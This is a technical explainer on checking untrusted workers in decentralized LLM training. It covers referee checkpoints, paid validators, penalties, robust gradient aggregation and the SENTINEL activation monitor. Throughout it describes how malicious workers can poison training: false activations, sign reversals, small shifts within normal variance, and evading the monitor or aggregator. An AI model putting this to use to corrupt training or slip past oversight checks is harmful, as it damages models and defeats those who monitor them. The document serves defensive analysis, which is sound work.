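In a run of 10,000 steps, each provider might save a checkpoint every 100 steps. After a dispute, both send the hashes of their 100 checkpoints. If the hashes agree up to step 3,700 and differ at step 3,800, the providers rerun the 100 steps in between, starting from the checkpoint at step 3,700, and send a hash for each step. These hashes show the first step on which they disagree, say step 3,742. The providers then send hashes for the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and the referee picks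 the first that differs.

Each provider must now disclose which operation it performed there and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the providers name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the client's description of the model. If their inputs differ, the referee traces them back to a checkpoint or an earlier operation on which both had agreed. The referee recomputes the operation only if the providers agree on it and its inputs but report different outputs. The providers can't change their answers midway, because the hash of each checkpoint already commits them to the hashes of all the operations in that step.

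Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes. With N checkpoints at each level, the providers rerun a fraction of the training equal to

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\dots=\frac1{N-1}$$

That is just over 5% for N = 20 and about 1% for N = 100. The checkpoints of an eight-billion-parameter model take up a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100. These figures cover only the weights, and restarting from a checkpoint with an Adam-type optimizer requires storing about three times as much.

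The guarantee requires only one honest provider, not an honest majority. If a quarter of all providers are malicious and the client picks three at random, the referee accepts a false result only if all three are malicious. The probability of that is 1.6%, about a tenth of the probability that at least two are malicious and could win a majority vote.

The referee does little computation, but the scheme as a whole requires a lot. At least two providers must run the entire program, using reproducible arithmetic that slows them down. In Arun and colleagues' measurements, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older T4. With two providers, the total is 3.3 times the computation of a single ordinary run on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. The baseline was ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the only format their software supported,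 although large runs commonly use faster 16-bit formats. The software also worked only for programs on a single GPU, and Arun and colleagues left pipeline parallelism to future work.

Dolatabadi and colleagues, citing Verde, call checkpoint-based verification ineffective against attacks on pipelines. They do not explain why, and Verde does not test such attacks. The structure of the grid suggests two possible reasons. A false activation at stage 8 reaches stage 9 immediately, long before anyone compares checkpoints. The comparison may also find no mismatch, because the all-reduce corrupts every replica of a stage equally. A mismatch would appear only if a second set of workers processed the same text, which would again mean duplicating the work.

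Checkpoints can't keep a false activation out of a live pipeline, but a referee could still establish afterwards who sent it. Arun and colleagues propose Verde for occasional audits and as a building block for decentralized training. One volunteer could do the work and another could repeat a random part of it, and the referee would be needed only when they disagree. Spot checks would then not require a large trusted machine, provided the replicas' arithmetic can be made reproducible across the whole grid.

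### IOTA: paid workers under secret observation

The IOTA network combines random recomputation with payment. The company Macrocosmos built it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline-parallel system modelled on SWARM, with a central orchestrator that assigns layers and directs traffic. The workers, called miners, train independently for a while and then synchronize their weights with the other miners at the same layer.

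Other participants, called validators, check the miners. At a full synchronization, a validator picks a miner at random and copies its weights and optimizer state. Without the miner knowing, the validator then reruns a portion of its training and compares the forward and backward results with those the miner submitted. Macrocosmos' operator guide, *Subnet 9 Validating*, describes the same procedure. Quinque and colleagues don't fix the share of miners under observation at any time. They chose the shortest possible observation period so that each validator could cover as many miners as possible.

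Each IOTA miner updates its own weights between synchronizations, so a validator can't check step 80 without having followed the previous 79. Validators therefore follow a miner for a whole period instead of sampling single steps. Suppose they follow 5% of the miners at a time, and a miner cheats on all 100 steps of a period. They would have a 5% chance of catching it, whereas a trusted machine that independently sampled 5% of the steps would have a 99.4% chance with the same amount of computation. Following a miner for the whole period works better against rare cheating, because the validator would see even a single false output.

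The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two arrays point in the same direction:

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the directions match exactly. The measure tolerates rounding differences but ignores length, so an activation multiplied by 100 would still score 1. Flipping a random 1% of the signs, which did clear damage in the *SENTINEL* experiments, leaves a similarity of about 0.98. Whether a validator would catch that attack depends on the threshold, and Quinque and colleagues don't give its value.

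A separate safeguard covers the averaging of weights. The system cuts a layer's weights into sections and assigns each section to a different pair of miners, who both compute the average. With 50 miners there are 1,225 pairs, and any two miners share exactly one section. In a test with 10 deceptive miners, their disagreements with everyone else exposed them. Quinque and colleagues argue that miners can't collude because each knows only its own sections. But two accomplices could compare their lists to find the section they share, and 10 accomplices would control 45 sections, or 3.7% of the layer. The safeguard also checks only the averaging. If a miner's own weights come from false computations, both members of a pair will correctly include them in the average.

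### What IOTA has shown so far

There is little evidence on how well these checks work under attack. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B*, a 2026 report for Macrocosmos, that the network opened to anyone in June 2025 to train a 15-billion-parameter model. It collapsed almost immediately because of overload and attacks, and the team then spent most of a year on small test models.

In 2026 it used the system in the early stages of training a model with 100 billion parameters. The 48 workers, 16 stages with three replicas each, were GPUs the team rented from several providers. It still lists admitting untrusted participants to such runs as future work. An app called Train at Home is open to the public, and according to The TAO Daily, a trade site, anyone with a Mac has been able to join since February 2026. Cruz describes the app as a demonstration and gives no figures on how many cheats it catches.

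Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant AI's run with a 72-billion-parameter model, also on Bittensor, admitted participants without prior approval. About 20 took part, each with eight high-end GPUs. But Cruz points out that every participant held the whole model, so nobody depended on a stranger's activations. The run was larger than any public IOTA experiment with untrusted workers, but it did not test checks between pipeline stages.

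The 100-billion-parameter run also shows a conflict between speed and oversight. Under IOTA's payment rules, a validator gives each miner it assesses a score that expires after a set time. Quinque and colleagues simulated these rules and found that if scores last less than ten hours, the network must synchronize several times an hour to keep pay stable. The 2026 run synchronized about every two hours, so a ten-hour score would cover only five cycles, even if a validator followed the miner in each. Cruz proposes ten times as many training steps between synchronizations, which would reduce idle time. If each step took as long as before, a cycle would last 17 hours, and a ten-hour score would expire before the next cycle began.

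### What penalties can deter

Checks that miss most false outputs can still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that a worker saves an amount g by skipping one step, the coordinator checks each step with probability q, and a failed check costs the worker a penalty P. Cheating loses money on average if

$$qP>g,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac gq$$

At q = 5%, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the saving. The coordinator must be able to collect this penalty, for instance from a deposit or from pay it has not yet released.

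IOTA reaches a similar result without fines. Miners earn a score only for backward passes in periods that a validator has followed and approved. A miner that does no honest work saves its computing costs but expects no income, so honest mining is the better choice whenever it is profitable. The rule doesn't deter a miner from sending an approximation that takes less compute but still passes the similarity test, since that earns full pay.

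A penalty that deters a lazy worker might not deter a rival or a vandal, whose gain from sabotage comes from outside the network. In Cruz's report, each GPU cost about $1.25 an hour and a step took roughly ten minutes, so skipping a step would save 21 cents. If 5% of steps were checked, a penalty of a little over $4 would deter a lazy worker. But if a false output forced all 48 machines to repeat one cycle of training and synchronization, the damage would be about $122.

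Larger penalties deter more attackers but also cost honest workers more when a check fails them by mistake. If one check in a hundred wrongly fails an honest worker, a $4 penalty costs that worker on average about 1% of what it spends on computation, and a $122 penalty costs it 29%. Heavy fines therefore need evidence as strong as a referee's finding about a specific operation, and a low similarity score is much weaker evidence than that.

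### Proofs instead of recomputation

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier repeat almost none of the work but requires the worker to do far more. The worker supplies a short mathematical certificate that it ran the agreed program correctly, which anyone can check quickly without an honest second provider. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the underlying data secret. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times for training, at which one second of work would need almost six days of proving. The most advanced system for language models that they describe takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, and it proves a fixed-point version of the arithmetic that GPUs perform. In June 2026 they proposed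 proving only randomly chosen parts of a run, with devices on the network to record what the machines send to one another. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of generating the proofs, and that a proof of concept would take about three years. They have not built the system, and they designed it for a single trainer's data centre, so it would have to change considerably to work for a pipeline run by strangers.

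## What does robust gradient aggregation protect, and where does it stop in a pipeline?

Robust aggregation doesn't require repeating work or producing proofs. It changes only the end of a training step, where the replicas of a stage normally average their parameter gradients. It replaces the average with a rule whose result a few false gradients can't move far. Researchers developed these rules for data-parallel training, where each worker holds the whole model and sends only its parameter gradient. They call a worker that may send anything "Byzantine".

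A plain average gives no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single worker can force any weighted average to take any value it likes. If seven replicas send p₁ to p₇ and the eighth wants the average to equal U, it sends

$$p_8 = 8U-(p_1+\dots+p_7)$$

Hitting U exactly requires knowing the other seven gradients, but a large enough vector will swamp them anyway.

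### Krum: choosing the gradient with the closest neighbours

Two cooperating attackers can defeat the obvious fix of picking the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends a vector so far away that it moves the centre of the whole group away from the honest gradients. The other sends a vector at the new centre, and that vector then has the smallest sum.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, therefore ignores remote vectors. Take n replicas, of which at most f are malicious. Each gradient gets a score that counts only its n − f − 2 closest neighbours, the set N_i:

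$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

Krum returns the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose six honest replicas send gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 for a single weight, and two malicious replicas each send −5. The average is −0.45, so the weight would move the wrong way. With f = 2, Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The gradient 1.0 has neighbours at 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10. The gradient 1.4 scores 0.54. Each malicious gradient is at distance zero from the other, but its next three neighbours are honest gradients, so it scores about 104. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score of the eight.

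Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so eight replicas are enough for two malicious workers, but three would require at least nine. The standard *SENTINEL* experiments, with two malicious workers at each open stage, therefore meet this condition, but the harder ones, with three, do not. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a different guarantee for a slightly altered Krum that holds whenever f < n/2, which allows three malicious replicas out of eight. But its bound on the squared error, measured against the spread of the honest gradients, is looser, with a constant of 9 for two malicious replicas and 15 for three.

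The original proof also requires the noise in honest gradients, which arises because each replica sees different text, to be small compared with the true gradient. This condition is harder to meet. For eight replicas with two malicious, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the standard deviation of a replica's gradient to stay below about 16% of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but a replica in the *SENTINEL* grid processes only 12 passages per step, so the condition probably fails there for much of the run. Krum also makes updates noisier because it returns only one replica's gradient, so each update to a stage uses 12 passages instead of 96. Its inventors discuss repeating the selection to keep more than one gradient.

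### Bulyan and centred clipping

Krum measures the distance between whole gradient vectors, so in a large model it can miss a large change to a single parameter. If two honest gradients differ by a typical amount δ in each of d parameters, the distance between them is δ√d. For a stage with 16 million parameters, that is 4,000 times δ. An attacker can match the honest replicas on almost every parameter, put nearly all of that distance into one, and still appear close to them. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, used this weakness to steer image classifiers towards useless solutions. Their analysis concerns plain gradient descent. AdamW, the optimizer in the SENTINEL runs, would weaken this attack because it limits how far a single weight can move in one step, however large the gradient.

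Their remedy, Bulyan, has two steps. It runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen gradient into a selected set S, until S holds n − 2f gradients. Then it treats every parameter k separately. It finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median, whose owners form the set M_k:

$$G[k]=\frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{i\in M_k}p_i[k]$$

Bulyan drops an extreme value in one parameter even if the rest of the gradient looks normal. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, where n is the number of replicas and f is the number of malicious workers. Tolerating one malicious worker therefore takes seven replicas and tolerating two takes eleven, so a stage with eight replicas can tolerate only one. In a stage of that size, Bulyan uses Krum to select six of the eight gradients, then averages four of the six values for each parameter.

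El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, under Bulyan, the amount an attacker can shift each parameter shrinks as the model grows. But *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the proof relies on a stronger assumption than usual, that the total distance between honest gradients doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Without that assumption, Bulyan's error is of the same order as Krum's.

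Centred clipping discards nobody. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a reference point v, normally the previous step's result, and limit how far each replica can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert p_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

A gradient within the radius τ counts in full. One outside it keeps its direction but counts as if it were at distance τ, so no replica can move the result by more than τ/n. In the example with eight gradients, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the honest replicas count in full and each malicious one contributes −0.5 instead of −6. The result is 0.925, while the average of the honest gradients is 1.07.

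The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious workers, so it doesn't apply to a stage with eight replicas if even one (12.5%) is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants are very loose, and their experimental results look much better. They trained an image classifier on 25 workers, of which 5 were malicious in most tests and 11 in one, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests.

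| Rule | Proven limit | Malicious replicas allowed out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | 0 |
| Krum, original | n > 2f + 2 | 2 |
| Krum, altered | n > 2f | 3 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 |
| Centred clipping | f ≤ n/10 | 0 |

Aggregation rules that favour the middle of a group of gradients can also fail with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With Krum and two kinds of median, the classifier learned only the two most common digits, because gradients from the other eight were always in the minority and looked like outliers. With centred clipping, it learned all ten. The same paper advises caution with Krum and medians on language tasks, where gradients often have extreme but legitimate values. If a replica draws a batch of source code or text in a rare language,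 its unusual gradient may contain what the model has yet to learn.

### Attacks that stay within normal variance

All these rules limit what an attacker can do in one step, but Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that this is not sufficient. Honest gradients vary, so a malicious worker can shift many parameters slightly in a chosen direction and stay within the range that honest workers produce. These shifts add up over thousands of steps. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack degraded an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, and it worked against Krum and Bulyan. The attackers needed to see only their own workers' data. Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX against this kind of attack.

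Noise can hide even a fairly crude attack. Suppose the noise in each replica's gradient is six times as long as the true gradient. Two honest gradients are then about 8.5 times the true gradient's length apart. If a worker reverses every sign of its gradient, the result is about 8.7 times that length from an honest gradient, so Krum would choose it almost as often as any other.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the problem affects every rule without a memory, meaning one that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps. For a malicious share δ and gradient variance σ², there are training problems on which any such rule keeps an error of at least the order of

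$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training continues. Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The theorem assumes at least four malicious workers, more than a stage with eight replicas is supposed to have, but the mechanism works the same way with fewer.

Their remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its own gradients, known as worker momentum:

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,p_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

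With β = 0.9, momentum averages gradients over roughly the last ten steps. Honest noise points in a different direction at each step and largely cancels, so its variance falls about tenfold. A malicious shift keeps its full size because it always points the same way. A shift that was one standard deviation of the noise is now about three, which gives a robust rule a chance of catching it. In the experiments, momentum helped nearly every rule.

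This works only if the same workers are malicious throughout. If the malicious set can change at every step, the error floor applies to all methods, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can return under a new name. A network that anyone can join lacks that protection.

### Aggregation for large language models

The classic experiments used small image classifiers. Later theoretical work produced stronger rules, which bound the error by a constant times the square root of the honest gradients' largest variance in any direction. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, explain that most of these rules miss their guarantees in practice on language models because finding that variance across all parameters takes too much computation. The one exception they know of is RandEigen,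 which projects the updates onto random lower-dimensional subspaces and filters them there. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) likewise reports a rule with strong error bounds whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input.

Huang and colleagues looked for a way past such a rule in federated fine-tuning, where data owners train copies of a model on their own text and send the updates to a server. Some owners hid a statistical watermark in their text so that they could later prove it had been used. Several existing watermarks survived plain averaging and two older robust rules, but RandEigen removed them. It is evidently sensitive, since the watermarked text was fluent and the updates did not harm the model. That sensitivity can help an open training run catch subtle attacks, but a rule that filters out harmless updates because their text comes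 from a slightly different source will also filter out honest volunteers with unusual data.

Tests of this kind are still small. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) evaluates existing models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters on text classification. In both papers from 2026, every participant holds the whole model, so neither covers the case where one worker's false output becomes another worker's input.

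### Do these rules apply to a pipeline at all?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that robust gradient aggregation methods don't work across pipeline stages. They say that activations from different workers belong to different layers and different text, so they can't be combined, and that each stage depends on the output of the one before. They add that Krum, Bulyan and centred clipping compare gradients for the full model, which no pipeline worker has, and that using these methods would mean copying parameters across stages.

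The argument is sound for activations but not for parameter gradients. Krum accepts vectors of any length, so they need not cover the whole model. The eight replicas of stage 9 have the same weights, and their parameter gradients all estimate the same quantity. Stage 9 can therefore run Krum on its own layer, and every other stage can do the same. This requires no copying across stages, because the grid already contains the replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues do this in a later experiment in the same paper.

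Robust aggregation can offer some protection against false activations, although it never examines activations. One worker's false activation contaminates one of the eight parameter gradients at each stage. If the error is large enough to matter, that gradient will often be an outlier, and Krum or Bulyan can exclude it. Both rules can tolerate a single attacker in the whole grid.

A few malicious workers can defeat robust aggregation because it tolerates only a limited number of contaminated gradients at each stage, however few workers caused them. A worker that falsifies only its parameter gradients affects only its own stage, so Krum can tolerate two such workers at each of the 13 open stages, or 26 in all. A worker that falsifies activations contaminates a gradient at every stage, so three of them in different pipelines exceed Krum's limit everywhere. Against this attack, Krum tolerates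 only 2 malicious workers wherever they are, down from 26, and Bulyan tolerates 1, down from 13.

If all 26 malicious workers in the standard experiments attacked at once, only about 2% of pipelines would be clean, an average of 0.2 out of eight. Only about six attack at a time, but that is still too many for Krum, which tolerates at most two contaminated pipelines out of eight. Six attackers in random pipelines contaminate 4.4 of the eight on average, and the chance that they contaminate two or fewer is below 1%.

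For half of the pipelines to be clean on average, the malicious share q at the 13 open stages must satisfy

$$(1-q)^{13}>\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<5.2\%$$

Even this is optimistic, since an average of one half leaves many arrangements with a contaminated majority. At a malicious share of 5%, the contaminated pipelines are a minority in only about 39% of random arrangements. At 1%, three or more of the eight are still contaminated about 6% of the time, which exceeds Krum's limit. These figures are calculated from the layout of the *SENTINEL* grid, not taken from a published experiment, and they count every pipeline with an active attacker as contaminated, no matter how little the attacker changes.

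False activation gradients do less damage because they travel only towards stage 1. If a quarter of the workers at each open stage were malicious, most parameter gradients would, on average, still be clean at stages 12 to 16 but contaminated at stages 1 to 11.

When most gradients are contaminated, a robust rule can do worse than a plain average. Suppose six workers in six different pipelines send zeros instead of their activations. A Llama layer has no constant terms, so it outputs zeros when given zeros, and its parameter gradient is also zero. At the stages after all six attackers, Krum receives six zero gradients and two honest ones. The six zero gradients each have a score of zero, so Krum returns zero and those stages stop learning. A plain average would have kept a quarter of the honest signal.

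### Random routing leaves no clean replicas

Robust aggregation relies on some replicas being clean and others contaminated, and SWARM's routing makes the two less distinct. In a fixed grid, one malicious worker leaves seven of the eight gradients at every other stage clean. In SWARM, the worker handles about an eighth of the micro-batches at its stage, and these pass through all the replicas at the other stages. Each replica sums the gradients from many micro-batches before the all-reduce, so the worker can contaminate every replica's gradient.

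If each replica processes 12 micro-batches between averages, the probability that none of them passed through the malicious worker is (7/8)¹², or 20%. With 32 micro-batches it is 1.4%, so almost every replica has a parameter gradient that is about one-eighth corrupted. The total contamination is the same as before, but there is no outlier to remove because the honest workers have all mixed corrupted values into their own results, and Krum would return one of these mixtures.

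Worker momentum doesn't solve this either, because it relies on the same replicas being faulty at every step, and random routing contaminates different honest workers each time. Within a single stage, this resembles the changing set of attackers for which Karimireddy and colleagues found convergence impossible.

### Krum and Bulyan combined with the monitor

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their monitor with robust aggregation, using Krum or Bulyan in place of the average in the all-reduce. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on FineWeb, a collection of web text, with three malicious workers out of eight at each open stage. Each attacker used a randomly assigned attack on activations or activation gradients. For comparison, the table adds two runs from another experiment, also on FineWeb. Precision is the share of banned workers that were malicious, recall is the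 share of malicious workers that the monitor banned, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Run on FineWeb | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with Krum | 93.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 3.873 |
| Monitor with Bulyan | 85.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 3.883 |
| Monitor with plain average | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 3.827 |
| No attack, plain average | – | – | – | 3.840 |

The paper concludes that the robust rules have no significant effect on convergence and that the two kinds of defence complement each other. The first claim is roughly right, though both rules gave a higher loss than a plain average, by 0.046 and 0.056. These differences may well be real, because final losses varied by less than 0.01 when the team repeated two other attacks with five random seeds each. One plausible cause is that Krum and Bulyan discard some gradients from honest workers.

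The runs are only loosely comparable because the number of open stages seems to have differed. The recall figures are consistent with the monitor missing seven of 36 malicious workers in the runs with Krum and Bulyan, and three of 39 in the run with a plain average.

The bigger gap is that the experiment includes no run with Krum or Bulyan alone. It shows that a monitored run still trains when one of these rules replaces the average, but not whether the rules stop any attack between stages. No attacker falsified a parameter gradient in the all-reduce either, so the experiment didn't test the rules against the attack they were designed for. Three malicious workers out of eight is also more than either rule is proven to tolerate.

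Banning workers lowers those limits further unless new workers replace them. If the monitor removes three of a stage's eight replicas, Krum's condition allows one malicious worker among the remaining five. Bulyan's guarantee lapses earlier, after the second ban, when six replicas remain.

### A false gradient in the all-reduce

The reason to combine the defences is the attack that *SENTINEL*'s threat model leaves out. A worker can send only honest signals to the verifiers and still submit a false parameter gradient to the other seven replicas. If the gradients are combined with a plain average, that worker can set the update for the whole stage.

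The monitor might detect the consequences, but it would probably misclassify them. All eight replicas apply the same false update, so at the next step all eight send unusual activations. When more than half of a stage's workers look abnormal at once, the monitor treats the change as a natural shift in the data or the model, clears the workers of suspicion and adapts its reference to the new values. If the change is sudden and extreme, the monitor might instead ban honest replicas for an update that another replica forged, because the published pseudocode bans workers for extreme deviations before it checks for a natural shift.

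Robust aggregation is the right tool here. The attack doesn't spread through the pipeline within the step, so only the malicious workers' own gradients are false. The usual per-stage limits therefore apply, and among eight workers Krum tolerates two malicious ones and Bulyan tolerates one. The rules need a trusted party that receives all eight gradients, or some substitute for one, which a normal all-reduce among volunteers doesn't provide. They also remain vulnerable to small shifts within normal variance unless the workers use momentum.

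The two defences also depend on each other. An attacker that evades the monitor by sending mildly false activations contaminates its pipeline's gradient at every stage. Each such gradient counts towards the number the aggregator can tolerate, which is one for Bulyan and two for Krum. In the combined experiment, seven malicious workers evaded the monitor. If they were in three or more different pipelines and kept attacking, they exceeded Krum's limit even if no worker falsified a parameter gradient.

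## How does monitoring activation statistics expose a dishonest worker?

SENTINEL tests every activation and activation gradient sent between stages, without recomputing any of them. At each boundary between stages, a verifier keeps a running reference for the signals that cross it, measures how far each new signal is from that reference, and checks whether the distance is within the usual range for honest workers. A worker whose signals keep falling outside this range is removed from the run.

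### The warm-up and the reference

The verifiers have nothing to compare signals with at the start of a run, so Dolatabadi and colleagues begin their experiments with a warm-up of 1,000 honest steps, during which the verifiers gather statistics but accuse nobody. With a shorter warm-up, the monitor banned many honest workers because training was still too volatile to set reliable limits.

An open run can have an honest warm-up only if the coordinator supplies the machines. In the paper's example, the coordinator first trains a 40-layer model on 40 of its own machines, one per layer. A step with the full batch takes about eight times as long during this warm-up as it does later, because a single pipeline does all the work. The coordinator then admits 280 volunteers as seven more replicas of every stage, after which it controls one worker in eight.

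The reference is an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average that gives recent values more weight. If h_{s,r,t} is the activation that replica r of stage s sends at step t, and the stage has d replicas, the verifier updates its reference m by

$$m_{s,t}=\beta\,m_{s,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_{s,r,t}$$

The verifier keeps a second reference for activation gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients, so about 90% of the weight falls on the last 22 steps for activations and the last 11 for gradients. The verifier compares each new signal with the reference from the step before, so a signal can't influence its own test. It also leaves flagged signals out of the average, which stops a detected attacker from moving the reference.

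The verifier averages activations position by position, so the reference is itself an array of about 12.6 million numbers. The eight replicas process different text, so averaging mostly cancels whatever is particular to one text and leaves the pattern that the stage produces for any text. An honest activation still includes the part particular to its own text, so it lies some way from the reference. The verifier knows how far honest activations usually lie from the average, but it can't work out the correct activation for a given passage.

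### What the four distances can see

The verifier measures the distance in four ways and flags a worker if any measurement is out of range. The table shows all four measurements for a toy signal of four numbers, with the reference (0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8).

| Signal | Mean absolute difference | Normalised Euclidean | Sign-flip ratio | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.10 |
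| Signs reversed: (−0.5, 0.3, −0.1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 3.95 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Tripled: (1.5, −0.9, 0.3, 2.7) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.85 |
| Reordered: (−0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.80 | 3.17 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Zeros: (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | undefined | 100% | 0.50 |

The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers:

$$D_1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i-m_i|$$

The average gap responds to wrong sizes, added noise and most substitutions, but it can barely register large changes to a small share of the numbers. Adding 100 to a thousand of the 12.6 million numbers in an activation raises the average gap by only about 0.008.

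The normalised Euclidean distance is much more sensitive to that kind of change because it squares the gaps. Before comparing the two arrays, the verifier subtracts each array's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The result depends only on the correlation ρ between signal and reference:

$$D_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar h_i-\bar m_i)^2=2(1-\rho)$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for unrelated arrays and 4 for exact opposites. Standardisation removes any positive rescaling or constant shift, so a worker that multiplies its activation by 100, or adds the same constant to every number, gets the same distance as an honest one. The distance is undefined for a constant array because the standard deviation is zero, so the software needs a special rule for that case.

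The sign-flip ratio is the share of positions where the signal and the reference have opposite signs. It detects reversed signs directly but doesn't measure differences in size.

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two clouds of points. The paper doesn't define the points, but each token's 1,024 numbers probably form one. The verifier projects both clouds onto a random line, sorts the two sets of values and averages the gaps between values of equal rank. It repeats this for several lines. In the toy example, the four numbers already lie on a line, so no projection is needed. The distance responds to changes in the overall spread or position of the values but not to changes in the order of the points, so if a worker shuffled the tokens of a correct activation, the other three measures would have to catch the error.

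All four measures can fail together when the reference has no stable pattern. Suppose honest activation gradients point in unrelated directions for different texts, so their average is close to zero. An honest activation gradient then has a correlation of about 0 with the reference and disagrees with it on about half of the signs. Reversing every sign leaves both figures about the same. The mean absolute difference also barely changes, because each number is as far from zero as before. The Wasserstein distance stays the same if positive and negative values are equally common. This would explain why, in the tests on C4, the monitor missed sign attacks on activation gradients but caught them on activations.

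### From an unusual distance to a violation

To decide which distances are unusual, the verifier keeps those it accepted over the past 100 steps. With eight replicas, that is up to 800 values for each stage and each measure. It finds their quartiles: a quarter of the values lie below q₁, half below the median q₂ and three quarters below q₃. A new distance D counts as a violation if

$$|D-q_2|\ \ge\ k\,(q_3-q_1)$$

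Suppose the quartiles of the mean absolute difference are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and k is 1.5. The interquartile range is 0.04, so the allowed deviation from the median is 0.06 and the limits are 0.04 and 0.16. The honest signal in the table, at 0.10, passes. The signal with reversed signs, at 0.95, is a violation.

The lower limit on distance also matters, because a worker that could estimate the reference might skip its computation and return a copy of the reference instead. The copy's distance would be zero, and the verifier would flag it as suspiciously close.

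Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the rule to the statistician John Tukey, but SENTINEL's version is stricter because it measures from the median. Tukey measured 1.5 interquartile ranges outwards from the quartiles, which would put the limits in the example at 0.02 and 0.18. For normally distributed distances and k = 1.5, Tukey's rule flags about 0.7% of honest values and SENTINEL's about 4.3%.

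Such a rate would be far too high for a test that runs thousands of times, so the verifier keeps adjusting k. It calculates the share of stored distances that fall outside the current limits. If the share exceeds a target, it widens the limits by multiplying k by a factor slightly above 1, up to ten times per update. If the share is far below the target, it narrows them in the same way. The standard runs used targets of 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for activation gradients.

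A window of 800 distances can't measure rates that low, since a single value outside the limits is already 0.125%. Both targets therefore require that no stored distance fall outside the limits. But a share of zero counts as far below the target, so the verifier narrows the limits until the most extreme stored distance is outside again. In effect, the limits stay close to the most extreme distance of the last 100 steps. If honest distances were independent and their distribution stable, a new one would exceed all 800 stored values about once in 800 tests. With four measures and two directions, an honest worker would have up to one violation every 100 steps.

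A further rule prevents this by requiring each limit to differ from the median by at least 15% for activations and 5% for activation gradients, whatever the window contains. The pseudocode marks this step as optional, but the method probably depends heavily on it. Only accepted distances enter the window, so without a minimum the verifier would keep discarding the most extreme honest values and tightening its limits around the rest. Dolatabadi and colleagues chose the minimum by trial for each configuration, using 35% for activations in a smaller GPT-2-style model and 20% in the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

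### Counting, forgiving and banning

The verifier counts each worker's violations and bans a worker when its count reaches five. It subtracts one from the count after 100 consecutive steps without a violation, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional strange batch. In the example, the worker that reverses its signs is banned after five steps.

A deviation of more than 100 times the normal threshold brings an immediate ban. In the example, that limit is 6 instead of 0.06. The reversed signal deviates by 0.85, so it only adds to the count. The sign-flip ratio can't exceed 1 and the normalised Euclidean distance can't exceed 4, so an immediate ban will usually come from one of the other two measures. Activation gradients are tiny, so a worker that replaces them with ones or ordinary random numbers exceeds the limit at once.

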